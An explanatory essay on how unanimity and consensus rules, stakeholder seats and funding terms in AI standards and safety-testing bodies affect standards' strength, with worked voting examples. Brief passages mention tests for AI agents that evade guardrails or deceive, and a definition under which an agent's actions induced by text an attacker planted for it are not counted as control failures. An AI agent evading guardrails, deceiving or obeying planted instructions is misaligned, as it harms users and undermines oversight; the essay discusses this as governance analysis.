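# Unanimity rules, stakeholder seats and fixed-term funding in AI standards and safety-testing bodies

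## What are these bodies, and what do their charters settle?

A multi-stakeholder body is an organisation in which companies, civil society groups and often governments make decisions together. Such bodies certify timber, inspect garment factories and run parts of the internet. In artificial intelligence, they write technical standards, and some test systems for dangerous abilities. Each has a charter, which here means the statutes, bylaws, procedural rules and grant agreements that govern it. Much of what a body achieves depends on its charter's rules for making decisions, allocating seats and receiving funding.

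### Standards and safety tests

A technical standard is a document that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use, so that different people can make or measure a thing in the same way. The usual international definition, which Croatia's standards institute HZN reproduces, adds that the document must be "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". This requirement for consensus is one reason voting rules matter so much in this field. *Circular No. A-119, Revised* (US Office of Management and Budget, 2016), which instructs federal agencies on the use of standards, counts definitions of terms, test methods, labelling and management practices as standards, but not codes of ethics or rules of professional conduct.

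*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) sorts AI standards into five types: terminology, process and management, measurement, product testing and performance, and the interfaces between systems. Most of the work up to 2024 was on terminology, followed by management standards. The best-known management standard is ISO/IEC 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two private federations of national standards bodies. It sets requirements for how an organisation runs its AI work, not for how a particular model must behave. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) point to a dataset of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards, and consider ISO/IEC 42001 about as widely adopted as any standard could be this early. Eswatini's standards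 authority plans to draw on it for a new AI safety centre, according to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026).

A definition can determine which incidents count as failures of control. In October 2026 three US agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent exceeds its instructions. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies count only "uninstructed" actions, and they treat an action as instructed if an attacker induced it by planting text for the agent to read. A developer that follows this definition would not class such a case as a failure of control, whatever the damage.

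A safety test checks whether an AI system can do something dangerous, or tends to. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants evaluations of what models can do in cybersecurity and biology, and also tests of whether AI agents try to get round safety guardrails or show signs of deception. A safety-testing body runs, commissions or certifies such tests. The tests mainly concern frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models.

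Conformity assessment, which links standards to tests, is a demonstration that a product, process or organisation fulfils stated requirements. It ranges from a supplier's own declaration to outside inspection and certification. In AI, the requirements themselves are unsettled. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) warns that there is no settled science of testing frontier models: benchmarks stop distinguishing between models once most score near the top, results come without error margins, and a certificate issued one day may not hold for a system that changes the next. Hassabis would revise the tests perhaps every quarter at first, whereas ISO and IEC typically revise a standard every five years. A body that revises its tests quarterly would use its decision rule far more often, so a slow rule would delay its work more.

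### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

A published standard binds no one until something else, most directly a law, makes it compulsory. Legislators can do this by citing the standard in a statute or regulation, which is called incorporation by reference. Under the European Union's AI Act, following the standards is optional but has a legal benefit. As Faveri and colleagues describe it, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, to write standards that match the Act, and a system that meets those standards is presumed to meet the Act's requirements. A company that chooses another route has to show for itself that it complies. In China, domestic AI standards are mandatory. Australia is moving in that direction for the most capable models. In November 2026 its government announced that it would legislate safety and security protections through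 the Australian AI Standards, with a new regulator and significant penalties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no start date and no threshold for who falls under the rules.

A standards body's charter can affect whether US federal agencies prefer its standards. *Circular No. A-119, Revised* requires agencies to use voluntary consensus standards in purchasing and regulation rather than standards unique to government, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that uses a government-unique standard must report its reasons. The preference covers standards from bodies whose process is open and balanced, with due process, appeals and consensus, so a committee dominated by a single interest may not qualify. Agencies can still use other standards where no suitable consensus standard exists.

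Contracts can also make standards binding between private parties. A bank that buys an AI system can require the supplier to meet a named standard, and a supplier that falls short is then in breach. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (2026) advises companies to review their contracts with AI developers for new safety and reporting obligations as US state laws take effect. California's law is already in force, New York's follows in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

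Public pledges are the least binding kind of commitment. Six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have promised the White House that they will hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place a month later. The pledges are voluntary (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), and they set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

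### Four kinds of body

The oldest kind of body is the formal standards committee. ISO and IEC run a joint committee for AI, JTC 1/SC 42, in which national delegations have equal votes. CEN and CENELEC do the equivalent work for Europe.

In a government-convened consortium, a public agency selects the members and sets the terms. The main American example is the NIST AI Consortium, which organisations join by signing a research agreement with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026).

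Industry-funded non-profits include MLCommons, an engineering body that builds shared AI benchmarks, and the Frontier Model Forum. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Forum (李, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, 2026). The term "multi-stakeholder" fits some of these bodies better than others, since the Forum's members are all companies.

The newest kind of body, the self-regulatory organisation, exists in AI only as proposals. It is a private body that sets and enforces rules for an industry, usually with that industry's funding. Most proposals cite as their model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Hassabis proposed a federally overseen version for frontier AI in July 2026. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since planned one without government oversight, the Standards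 Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

### Decision rules

A decision rule states how much agreement a body needs before it can act. To see how these rules differ, suppose a board has six seats for developers, three for civil society groups and three for government agencies. Nine members favour a draft standard, and three developers oppose it.

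| Rule | What a decision needs | What happens to the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | The agreement of every member, so that one refusal blocks it | It fails, and any one of the three could have stopped it alone |
| Consensus | General agreement without sustained opposition | It passes if the three stand aside, and stalls if they keep up their opposition |
| Rough consensus | A chair's judgement that the group has answered the objections, even if some members still object | It passes if the chair so finds |
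| Fallback vote (here two thirds) | A vote that the charter allows once the members have tried for consensus and failed | It passes, with nine votes where eight are enough |
| Chamber majority | A majority within each stakeholder group separately | It fails, because the developers split three to three |

A fallback vote may need a simple majority or a supermajority, which is any required share of votes above one half. ISO/IEC (1994), for example, required approval from at least 75 per cent of the national bodies casting a vote before a draft could become an International Standard. On the twelve-seat board, that would mean nine votes, exactly the number the draft has. The draft would still fail under a chamber majority, because that rule protects each group from being outvoted by the others.

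Consensus is the least consistently defined of these terms. *Circular No. A-119, Revised* defines it as "general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity", but some bodies treat consensus and unanimity as the same thing. Rulebooks also differ on what counts as sustained opposition and who decides whether it exists. An organisation that describes itself as a consensus body may therefore give every member a veto or let the chair make the final decision.

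Every rule also needs a default outcome that applies if the body fails to agree. An earlier standard may stay in force, a regulator may write the rule, or there may be no standard. Charters often omit the default. It matters a great deal in a negotiation, because a member that is content with the default can refuse a poor compromise that members who dread it would accept.

### Seats and money

Members with voting seats take part in decisions, while those with advisory seats can only comment. A board can therefore list a dozen civil society organisations among its participants and still leave every decision to companies. *Circular No. A-119, Revised* asks for "meaningful involvement from a broad range of parties", with no single interest dominating. It also tells agencies to look at barriers such as membership fees, which can keep small firms and public interest groups out of a process that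 is formally open to them.

Funding terms cover who pays, for how long and on what conditions. ISO and IEC have their own income from royalties on the standards they publish, most of which readers have to buy. Many newer bodies depend on fixed-term funding, which somebody must renew or replace when the term ends. Hassabis expects most of the money for a frontier AI standards body to come from industry, since large-scale testing needs expensive computing power and staff whom the developers also want to hire. The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes letting developers pay for shared testing equipment but not for the work of defining what "safe" means. It compares companies that fund their own evaluators with the credit-rating agencies of 2008, whose fees came from the issuers of the securities they rated. The comparison is a warning about incentives, and there is no evidence yet on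 how an AI body with such funding would behave.

### Why the choices interact

Charter choices affect a standard's content (how demanding and specific it is), stalemate (when and for how long the body cannot decide) and durability (how many years the body keeps working). The twelve-seat board is a counterexample to pairing each choice with a single effect, such as decision rules with content and funding with durability.

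In this example, the board has a unanimity rule and a single three-year grant. Its first task is to write a standard requiring developers to let outsiders test, before release, whether a model can help people make biological weapons. After a year, eleven members agree, but one developer refuses because the tests would delay its next product. Without unanimity there is no standard, so that developer can carry on as before.

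The other eleven can weaken the draft until the twelfth accepts it, or they can hold out, which uses up the grant. Staff begin to look for other jobs well before month 36, and a funder who considers renewal in month 30 finds a body that has published nothing. The end date therefore favours the member that likes the default, though the funder may have meant it to encourage the body to finish. Two likely results are a thin standard shortly before the renewal decision and no standard at all. If the grant comes from the developers themselves, they can reject the draft and later refuse to renew the funding.

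Under unanimity, one developer can block a draft as effectively as six can, but giving developers half the seats makes a refusal more likely. If each developer had a 10 per cent chance of rejecting a given draft, independently of the others, the chance of at least one rejection would be 19 per cent with two developers on the board and 47 per cent with six. In practice the gap would be narrower, because developers share many interests and would tend to refuse the same drafts.

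If a two-thirds fallback vote replaced unanimity, the lone developer would lose its veto. The six developers together would keep one, because the other six votes fall short of the eight needed, and the share of seats would matter far more than it does under unanimity. If permanent funding replaced the grant, a refusal would no longer threaten the body's existence, but the members would also lose a reason to settle. If instead a regulator were to write the rule after three years without agreement by the board, the same deadline would put the most pressure on the developer that had been happy to wait.

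## What does "consensus" mean in the rulebooks, and who can block?

Under the rulebooks of the main standards bodies, consensus requires much less than unanimity. A chair judges whether the members broadly agree, and the members eventually vote. One objector can delay a draft at several points but can rarely stop it. Stopping a draft takes a blocking minority, and its size depends on rules such as how the body treats abstentions.

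### Who decides that there is agreement

ISO and IEC set out their procedures in a joint rulebook, the Directives. The 2026 edition is the first to apply the same procedures to all their committees, including the joint committee for AI. It defines consensus as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" (ISO/IEC, 2026). Opposition counts as sustained only if someone has voiced it at a minuted meeting and "an important part of the concerned interest" keeps it up. The committee's leadership decides, case by case, what the concerned interests are.

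Suppose one AI developer's expert objects to a test method at every meeting, while the other developers' experts are content. If the leadership treats developers as a single interest, it can find that the objection does not meet the definition of sustained opposition, record it in the minutes and proceed. If it finds that the opposition is sustained, it has to try in good faith to resolve it, but can proceed if that fails. The Directives state that sustained opposition is not a right of veto. If consensus on a revised draft is in doubt, a two-thirds vote of the committee's active members can settle it. Active members, or P-members, are national standards bodies that have signed up to take part in the committee and vote on its drafts.

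This gives the chair considerable power. Chairs have no vote and must set aside their national position, but the national body that runs the committee's secretariat nominates them.

The chair has a similar role at CEN and CENELEC, but the fallback voting threshold is lower. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), the chair first seeks a unanimous decision, then consensus. If neither is possible and doubt remains, a majority of the national members can decide, provided the committee records any sustained opposition.

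The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the US organisations that write standards and sets their minimum procedures. ANSI (2025) defines consensus as substantial agreement among the parties directly affected, which means "more than a simple majority, but not necessarily unanimity". ANSI (2026) told developers in February that those requirements remain in effect unchanged. Each organisation writes its own test of consensus, subject to ANSI's approval. AAMI, which develops standards for medical devices, requires at least two thirds of ballots to be returned and two thirds of those voting to approve. It may also look at how each interest group voted, which is a mild form of chamber majority.

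| | ISO/IEC | CEN-CENELEC | ANSI-accredited developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges consensus | The committee chair, with the secretary | The committee chair | The developer, under its own written test |
| What counts as a lasting objection | Opposition on record that an important part of a concerned interest maintains | Sustained opposition, as the chair assesses it | A negative vote or public comment that the objector has not withdrawn and the developer has not satisfied |
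| Vote if consensus is in doubt | Two thirds of active members voting | Majority of national members | The consensus vote itself |
| Vote to adopt a standard | Two thirds of active members' votes in favour, and at most a quarter of all votes against | CEN: 55% of members voting, with 65% of their population. CENELEC: a simple majority, with 71% of weighted votes | Set by the developer. ANSI's example is a majority of members casting a vote and two thirds of those voting in favour |
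| Who may vote | National bodies, one vote each | National members, one vote each, plus a weighted count | Members of the body that approves the standard, who may represent companies, users or agencies |
| Who hears appeals | The parent committee, then the technical management board, then the council board | The Technical Board | The developer, then ANSI |

A company has no vote of its own at ISO, IEC, CEN or CENELEC. To block a draft there, an AI developer has to persuade several national bodies, each of which is supposed to weigh all the interests in its country. In an ANSI-accredited body, the same company may hold a voting seat.

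### Bodies without a vote

IEEE, the engineers' association, puts its standards to a ballot, and the World Wide Web Consortium allows a chair to call a vote once discussion has failed. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's protocols, is an exception. It has no formal membership and therefore no list of voters. Instead, its working group chairs judge whether there is rough consensus, guided by RFC 7282, a 2014 document. Chairs sometimes ask a room to hum to gauge opinion, but they are not supposed to treat the louder hum as the winner. An unanswered technical objection from a few people can outweigh the support of many. Anyone who thinks a chair has judged wrongly can appeal to the IETF's steering group and then to its architecture board.

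Some smaller groups within the voting organisations also work without votes. An ISO working group, where experts draft the text, operates by consensus, but it only makes recommendations to a committee that can vote. CEN and CENELEC's strategic advisory groups take their disagreements to the Technical Board.

The European rules do give organisations a veto in one arrangement, when CEN or CENELEC shares a joint technical body with ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute. If opposition persists, the chair of that body can call a vote. Each organisation then polls its own members under its own rules, and a country can be outvoted at that stage. The decision stands only if every organisation approves, and CEN-CENELEC do not let an organisation abstain.

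### How an expected vote changes the talks

An objecting member's bargaining power during the consensus stage depends on the likely vote. If a text can pass with up to nine refusals and the drafters expect two, they can leave it unchanged. If they expect ten, they need one more member's support, and the objector who is easiest to win over can ask for a change. Drafters may stop making concessions once they think they have enough votes, so an objector gains more by finding allies than by repeating the objection.

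Several rules push this bargaining into the early stages. ISO/IEC ask national bodies to make their positions clear early in the work, not at the final ballot. CEN-CENELEC advise working group experts to know the national positions, so that members are less likely to reject the draft later. Both systems forbid yes votes that depend on a change to the text, as well as formal discussion of a document at official meetings while it is out for ballot. A national body that would accept a draft only with one clause removed has to get that clause removed before the ballot, or vote no and explain why.

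The decisive vote in Europe may soon come earlier. Members vote first at the Enquiry, a 12-week public consultation, and again at an eight-week Formal Vote. A committee can already skip the Formal Vote if the Enquiry succeeds and it makes no technical changes to the draft. CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process* sets out a plan to make direct publication the default after a positive Enquiry. Countries that save their objections for the Formal Vote would then often have no chance to raise them.

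ANSI's rules require a standard's developer to report each unresolved objection to the voting members, who can then change their votes. A lone objector with a good technical argument may have a better chance at ANSI than at ISO, where the committee cannot make technical changes once the final ballot has begun.

The consequences of losing a vote also affect how hard members bargain. A national body that is outvoted on a European standard normally still has to publish it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting one. ISO and IEC members have a right to adopt an international standard, but an outvoted member can decline to.

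### An ISO ballot in numbers

An ISO/IEC draft first goes to all national bodies for a 12-week enquiry vote. If the committee then makes technical changes, the draft usually goes to a six-week final vote. To pass either vote, a draft needs at least two thirds of the votes from active members to be in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes to be negative. National bodies that are not active in the committee can also vote, but their votes count only towards the one-quarter limit.

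Suppose all 30 active members of a committee vote, along with six other national bodies. If ten active members vote against the draft, the other 20 make up exactly two thirds, so the draft meets the first requirement. But ten votes against is more than a quarter of the 36 cast, so the draft fails.

| Case | Active members, for and against | Other bodies, for and against | Negative share of all votes | Result |
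|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine active members refuse | 21 to 9 | 6 to 0 | 25.0% | Passes |
| Ten active members refuse | 20 to 10 | 6 to 0 | 27.8% | Fails |
| Eight refuse and the six other bodies abstain | 22 to 8 | 0 to 0 | 26.7% | Fails |
| Ten refuse, but two give no technical comments | 20 to 8 | 6 to 0 | 23.5% | Passes |

The last two cases depend on which votes count. ISO and IEC exclude abstentions, so a supporter who abstains makes it easier for opponents to block a draft. They also exclude negative votes submitted without technical comments, so a country that opposes a draft for political or commercial reasons has to give a technical reason for its vote to count.

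If a draft is defeated, the committee can revise it and try again, cancel the project, or publish the text as a Technical Specification, which is less settled but may still contain requirements. Publishing a Technical Specification needs the support of only two thirds of the active members voting, with no one-quarter limit. If the ten objectors in the second case voted the same way again, the 20 supporters would have just enough votes to publish. A member that expects this has less to gain from blocking the full standard.

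Opponents can also stop a project before there is a draft, sometimes just by not taking part. In a committee of this size, a new project normally needs a two-thirds vote and five active members who approve it and nominate experts. If only four nominate experts, the project normally does not go ahead, even if every member supports it.

ANSI's seat limits interact with its voting rules in a similar way. Under its traditional criteria, no single interest group should hold more than a third of the seats on a body dealing with safety-related standards. On the twelve-seat board from earlier, that would cut the developers from six seats to four. If all four voted against a draft and the other eight members approved it, the draft would pass with exactly two thirds. If one of the eight abstained, the draft would get only seven votes out of eleven, which is less than two thirds, and the developers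 would block it.

### A European ballot in numbers

A CEN standard needs votes in favour from 55 per cent of the members voting, and those members must represent at least 65 per cent of the population of all the countries voting. CENELEC uses a simple majority and a fixed table of weights, with a threshold of 71 per cent.

Both organisations can count votes in two ways. One count covers all 34 members, including the United Kingdom, Türkiye, Switzerland, Serbia and North Macedonia. The other covers only the 29 members from the European Economic Area (EEA), which here means the EU states, Norway and Iceland. For ordinary standards, the EEA count is used only if the full count fails, and a standard passes if either count succeeds. For standards that the European Commission has requested, both counts always take place. These include the AI Act's standards, which are running late. CEN-CENELEC's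 *Voting policy* traces the separate treatment to a 2022 EU regulation.

If all 34 members voted on a Commission-requested standard and only Germany, France and Italy voted against it, the 2026 weights would give the following results.

| Count | Members in favour | Weight in favour | Weight needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEN, all 34 members | 91.2% | 66.4% | 65% | Passes |
| CEN, 29 EEA members | 89.7% | 53.7% | 65% | Fails |
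| CENELEC, all 34 members | 91.2% | 78.9% | 71% | Passes |
| CENELEC, 29 EEA members | 89.7% | 73.9% | 71% | Passes |

Under CEN's rules, the split result goes to the Technical Board for discussion. If the board cannot reach consensus, the EEA members take a final weighted vote. If that vote uses the same thresholds and no member changes sides, the three countries will block the standard. The full count would have been enough to adopt an ordinary standard over their objections.

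It takes at least three countries to make the EEA count fail at CEN. Germany and France fall just short on their own, because the other members represent 66.7 per cent of the EEA population, but adding Austria is enough. Small countries can also block by number. The 14 least populous EEA members, from Iceland up to Denmark, have about 9 per cent of the population, but if they all refuse, only 15 of 29 members remain in favour, which is below the required 55 per cent. Countries outside the EEA cannot block a Commission-requested standard, because success in the EEA count is sufficient. Blocking an ordinary CEN standard takes at least four countries, for example Germany, France, Italy and Spain.

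Under CENELEC's rules, the same three countries could block the standard only if a fourth joined them. This matters for AI because CEN and CENELEC write their AI standards in a joint committee. Each project follows the voting rules of whichever organisation leads it, and the committee can change the lead by simple majority if it judges that the content requires it. In principle, a majority could transfer a draft to CENELEC's lead so that three large countries could no longer block it on their own. Because the regulations give content as the ground for changing the lead, a country that suspected another motive would have an argument for an appeal.

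### What one objector can still do

A single national body can cause delay at ISO and IEC. It can force a vote on a question the committee hoped to pass without one. It can also keep a document off the agenda if the secretariat sent it out late, because every active member present has to agree to take it up. Two active members together can insist on a meeting to discuss a committee draft the secretariat wanted to send forward.

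An active member can also appeal within eight weeks of a decision. An appeal about a draft must raise a question of principle or a risk to the reputation of ISO or IEC. Work continues during an appeal, up to and including the final vote, so appealing is a poor way to delay a standard. It is a more effective way to do so in the American system, because ANSI requires a developer to finish its own appeals process before submitting its final evidence of consensus.

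The ISO/IEC enquiry ballot takes 12 weeks even when nobody opposes the draft, which is almost the whole quarterly cycle that Hassabis has in mind for frontier AI tests. ANSI has a faster route, the provisional standard, for limited circumstances. It needs approval from two thirds of those voting, and the ballot can be as short as two weeks. The standards developer does not have to resolve objections or offer an appeal before issuing it, but must start the full process within 45 days and withdraw the provisional text within two years, whether or not the members have reached consensus by then.

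## What does a unanimity rule do to the content of a standard?

A unanimity rule keeps a standard close to the default, which is whatever applies if members don't agree. It tends to produce a weak standard when the default is no rule, but it protects a default that is already strict from members who want to relax it. The main standards bodies settled on weaker forms of consensus. A new AI body could choose unanimity, and developers that fear being outvoted have a reason to ask for it.

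### The cost of agreeing and the cost of losing

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out the basic trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* considers a person who has to choose a group's voting rule before knowing what the votes will be about. Requiring more votes reduces the harm this person expects from decisions that other members impose. Under unanimity that harm is zero, because everyone can block what would hurt them. But requiring more votes also increases the time and effort the person expects agreement to take. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two.

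Agreement becomes harder to reach as a rule requires more votes, and the difficulty rises most steeply near unanimity. If a decision needs seven votes out of twelve and one member asks for too much, the others can turn to someone else. Under unanimity they have no substitute, so each member can hold out for most of the gain. Buchanan and Tullock expected stubborn members to do best in such talks and large groups to find agreement almost impossible.

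They recommended different rules for different kinds of decisions. People will put up with slow bargaining to protect themselves from a severe loss, such as one caused by a change in what they may do with their land, but not to settle routine services. By the same reasoning, a developer might accept a majority vote on the format of test reports but still want a veto over rules that could keep its models off the market.

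Buchanan and Tullock's theory fits AI bodies imperfectly. It assumes that people choosing a voting rule do not know which side of future votes they will be on, but a frontier developer knows that the tests will apply to its own models. The theory also leaves out harm to people who are not members. If a board unanimously adopts a weak test for biological weapons risks, no member has been outvoted, but people outside the board bear the risk.

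### Five members and a testing window

In this invented example, a five-member body has to decide how many days outside testers get with a model before its release. The members want 5, 10, 20, 30 and 45 days, and each prefers options closer to its own number.

If the default is no testing window, the member that wants five days will accept at most 10, because 10 days is as far from its preference as no window is. The other four members would also accept 10 days, so that is the longest window unanimity allows. Under majority rule the result is 20 days, which beats any other length in a head-to-head vote.

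Now suppose a law already requires 30 days unless the body agrees on something else. The member who wants 30 days will veto any change, so unanimity keeps the window at 30. Under majority rule, the three members who want shorter windows cut it to 20.

The table also includes a two-thirds vote, which requires four of the five members, and a default of 60 days. Where it gives a range, the result depends on who makes the proposals.

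| Default | Unanimity | Two-thirds vote | Simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| No window | 5 to 10 days | 10 to 20 days | 20 days |
| 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 20 days |
| 60 days | 30 to 45 days | 10 to 30 days | 20 days |

A supporter of strict testing should therefore want majority rule when the default is no window, and unanimity when the default is a 30-day window. Under unanimity, changing the default from no window to 60 days changes the result far more than most drafting could.

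Political scientists have found the same pattern in governments. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, coined the term "veto player" for any person or group that must agree before a policy can change. Change is harder when there are more veto players, when their positions are further apart and when each is more united internally. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, argued that having many veto players keeps budget deficits where they already are, whether high, as in Italy, or low, as in Switzerland. Other researchers had argued that divided governments cause large deficits.

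In the testing example, where the default is no window, the number of members matters less than how far their preferences are from that default. Adding a sixth member who wanted 25 days would leave the unanimous result unchanged, but adding one who wanted two days would cut the longest window that every member would accept from 10 days to four.

Control of the agenda also matters, and matters more when the voting rule allows more change. If there is no window yet and the 45-day member can make a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal, it could get almost 40 days under majority rule, because the 20-day member would still prefer that to no window. Under unanimity it could get at most 10 days. A charter that replaces unanimity with majority voting therefore also needs to specify who can propose and amend.

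### Why the first agreement can be hard to change

Buchanan and Tullock's argument for unanimity works best for a single decision. In *The Joint-Decision Trap*, Scharpf (1988) examined what happens when the same members keep deciding together and cannot easily leave. His evidence came from West German federalism and the European Community, where member governments took part in central decisions and in practice all had to agree. Once they adopted a common policy, it stayed in place unless they all agreed to change it. Any government that still benefited from the policy could therefore block reform, even after circumstances had changed and the policy no longer served its original purpose. Scharpf's main example was the Community's farm policy, which kept producing expensive surpluses.

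The same thing can happen to the testing window. Once the five members agree on 10 days, that becomes the default. Suppose new models are so much riskier that every member now wants a window twice as long as before, making their preferences 10, 20, 40, 60 and 90 days. The member that wants 10 days already has them, so it vetoes any increase. If there had been no window already, the same five members could have agreed on as many as 20 days. An early standard can leave the body with weaker tests than it would have adopted if it had waited. An expiry clause for the old window would remove this obstacle, but the body would have no window at all if the new talks failed.

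Scharpf did not think unanimity always had this effect. Members who care more about a shared goal than about their own gains can accept a loss for the good of the group. Scharpf called this "problem solving", as opposed to bargaining, and thought it needed trust or a shared sense of danger. It is also fragile, because members who suspect that the costs are unfairly divided start to use their vetoes on technical questions to improve their own position. Engineers who agree that a test is sound may still fail to adopt it because their employers disagree about who should pay for it.

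### Paying for a vote

Members can sometimes avoid the default by compensating those who would lose from a change. In their chapter *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock argued that if bargaining took no time or effort, a worthwhile change could always win unanimous support, because those who gained could compensate everyone else.

Suppose each member loses $1 million for every day the window differs from the length it wants. If the body moves from no window to 20 days, the five-day member is $10 million worse off and the 10-day member is no worse off. The other three gain $20 million each, so they can afford to pay the five-day member to consent. If the default is 30 days, the three members who want shorter windows can pay the other two to accept 20. With payments, unanimity can reach the same result as majority rule from either starting point, but the default determines who pays.

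Bargaining has costs, however. The five-day member needs $10 million to break even, but it can ask for nearly all of the $60 million the others stand to gain. The 10-day member can demand a share as well. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) presents a more recent model, in which members can announce in advance that they will reject any offer below a certain level. Under unanimity, such announcements can always lead to an outcome that wastes some of the gains from agreement. The waste can be avoided only if the group is small enough and the announcements are likely enough to bind.

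Scharpf pointed out that compensation also fails when nobody can put a price on the loss or say who will suffer it. Safety testing has this problem. A developer can estimate what a month's delay would cost it, but the benefit of waiting is a lower chance of a harm that might fall on anyone. A civil society group that wants a longer window is also unlikely to have $10 million to offer a developer.

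### Weakening the text

Drafters who cannot pay members to agree can change the text instead, for example by choosing wording that members can interpret differently. Members that want five days and members that want 45 could all vote for "adequate time for testing", since each could claim that its preferred period was adequate.

Published AI documents contain a good deal of such wording. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) examines robustness, which roughly means how well a system keeps working when its inputs change. It describes ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, the international report on robustness that Europe has adopted, as "highly generic". The report defines robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which leaves open which changes a system must withstand and how large a drop in performance is acceptable.

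Another way is to offer options. The same report lists several measures of performance, including accuracy, precision and recall, which developers can use separately or together. This makes technical sense because different uses call for different measures. Tamponi and colleagues explain that a filter that selects safe videos for children should have high precision, meaning that very few of the videos it lets through are harmful, because blocking some harmless videos matters less than letting harmful ones through.

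A free choice of measure can nevertheless hide a bad result. Suppose two filters each judge 900 harmless and 100 harmful videos.

| | Harmless videos let through | Harmful videos let through | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 850 | 30 | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| Filter B | 600 | 1 | 69.9% | 99.8% |

Filter A lets through 30 times as many harmful videos as filter B, but its developer could report only accuracy and appear to have the better product. If a standard required a minimum precision of 99 per cent, only filter B would pass.

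Drafters can also replace a threshold with a required process. The body might require each developer to document how it chose its testing period, without setting a minimum. A developer that wanted to test for one day could comply by writing down its reasons. ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI, regulates processes in this way. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) found that some documents on trustworthy AI cover particular measurements, while others cover the steps developers should take to manage risks.

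A side deal can win a member's vote without changing the text of the standard. The member votes for the draft in return for something elsewhere, such as support for its own proposal in another committee. Published AI standards do not record such deals, so readers cannot tell from them how common the deals are. Scharpf gives a German example from outside AI. When declining industrial areas needed help, the regions that already received aid would not accept less, so the federal government had to spend extra money on new programmes on top of the old ones.

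### Other explanations for vague AI standards

Not every vague AI standard is the product of a veto. ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC can all adopt standards over the objections of some members, and their AI documents are vague anyway. A blocking minority can still demand softer wording, but there are at least three other explanations for the vagueness.

The first concerns scope. Tamponi and colleagues blame the attempt to cover every kind of AI system in one document, since a test that suits a medical scanner may be useless for a chatbot. Galisai (2026) adds that methods for evaluating AI are immature and that the same system can behave differently from one run to the next. Galisai proposes putting duties about process and evidence in general standards and leaving thresholds to separate documents for each sector. On this view, a process requirement may be the most that a general standard can sensibly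 contain.

Drafters may also be reluctant to make political choices. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but, as *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) points out, does not explain how to determine it. Gornet (2025), whose research included interviews with members of the European committee that writes the Act's standards, argues in *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* that standards bodies cautiously keep their documents general on such questions. *Standardised bias?* reports a similar pattern at ISO, where the documents on bias in AI do not confront the disagreement over what counts as bias. This explanation is compatible with bargaining, because a committee that expects a dispute over a number may never propose one.

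Vague criteria also appear where there is no committee. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that decisions about acceptable risk in frontier AI mostly rely on capability thresholds. Such a threshold might require extra safeguards once a model can help with a certain type of cyberattack, but it does not state how likely or severe a harm would have to be. Frontier developers set many of these thresholds in their own safety policies, where no other organisation has a veto.

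The drafting history would be better evidence than the finished text for why a standard lacks a specific number. If an early draft contained a 30-day minimum that disappeared after one member objected, with no new technical argument, bargaining would be the likely cause. If no draft ever contained a number, scope or weak science would be a more plausible explanation.

Whatever the cause, vagueness matters more when a standard has legal effects. Gornet and Maxwell explain that under the AI Act, providers of certain high-risk systems can avoid an outside assessment if they apply the harmonised standards. If those standards contain few firm requirements, a provider could assess itself against criteria that are easy to meet.

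### When unanimity is the better rule

The best argument for unanimity is that an outvoted member may not comply. In *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, Maggi and Morelli (2006) modelled organisations with no outside authority to enforce their decisions. In their 2003 working paper of the same name, they assumed that a joint action works only if every member takes part, and that members do not know in advance which actions they will favour. An outvoted member compares what it would save by defecting now with what it would lose if cooperation ended.

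In an invented example, five developers vote on one new test requirement at a time. If all five comply, each receives a benefit of 10. Complying costs each developer either 4 or 16, with equal probability and independently of the others. With full compliance, each developer therefore either gains 6 or loses 6 from a requirement.

| Votes required | Average gain per developer per vote | Minimum value of the next vote, relative to today's |
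|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 1.13 | 84% |
| Four of five | 0.75 | 89% |
| Five of five | 0.19 | None |

Majority rule produces six times the gain of unanimity, but only if outvoted developers comply. An outvoted developer can save 6 by ignoring the decision, so it will comply only if future cooperation is worth at least that much to it. This means valuing each vote at 84 per cent or more of the one before it. If developers are less patient than this, or are likely to leave the body, they will not comply when outvoted and majority rule will fail. Unanimity still works in these conditions because no developer has to act against its own interests.

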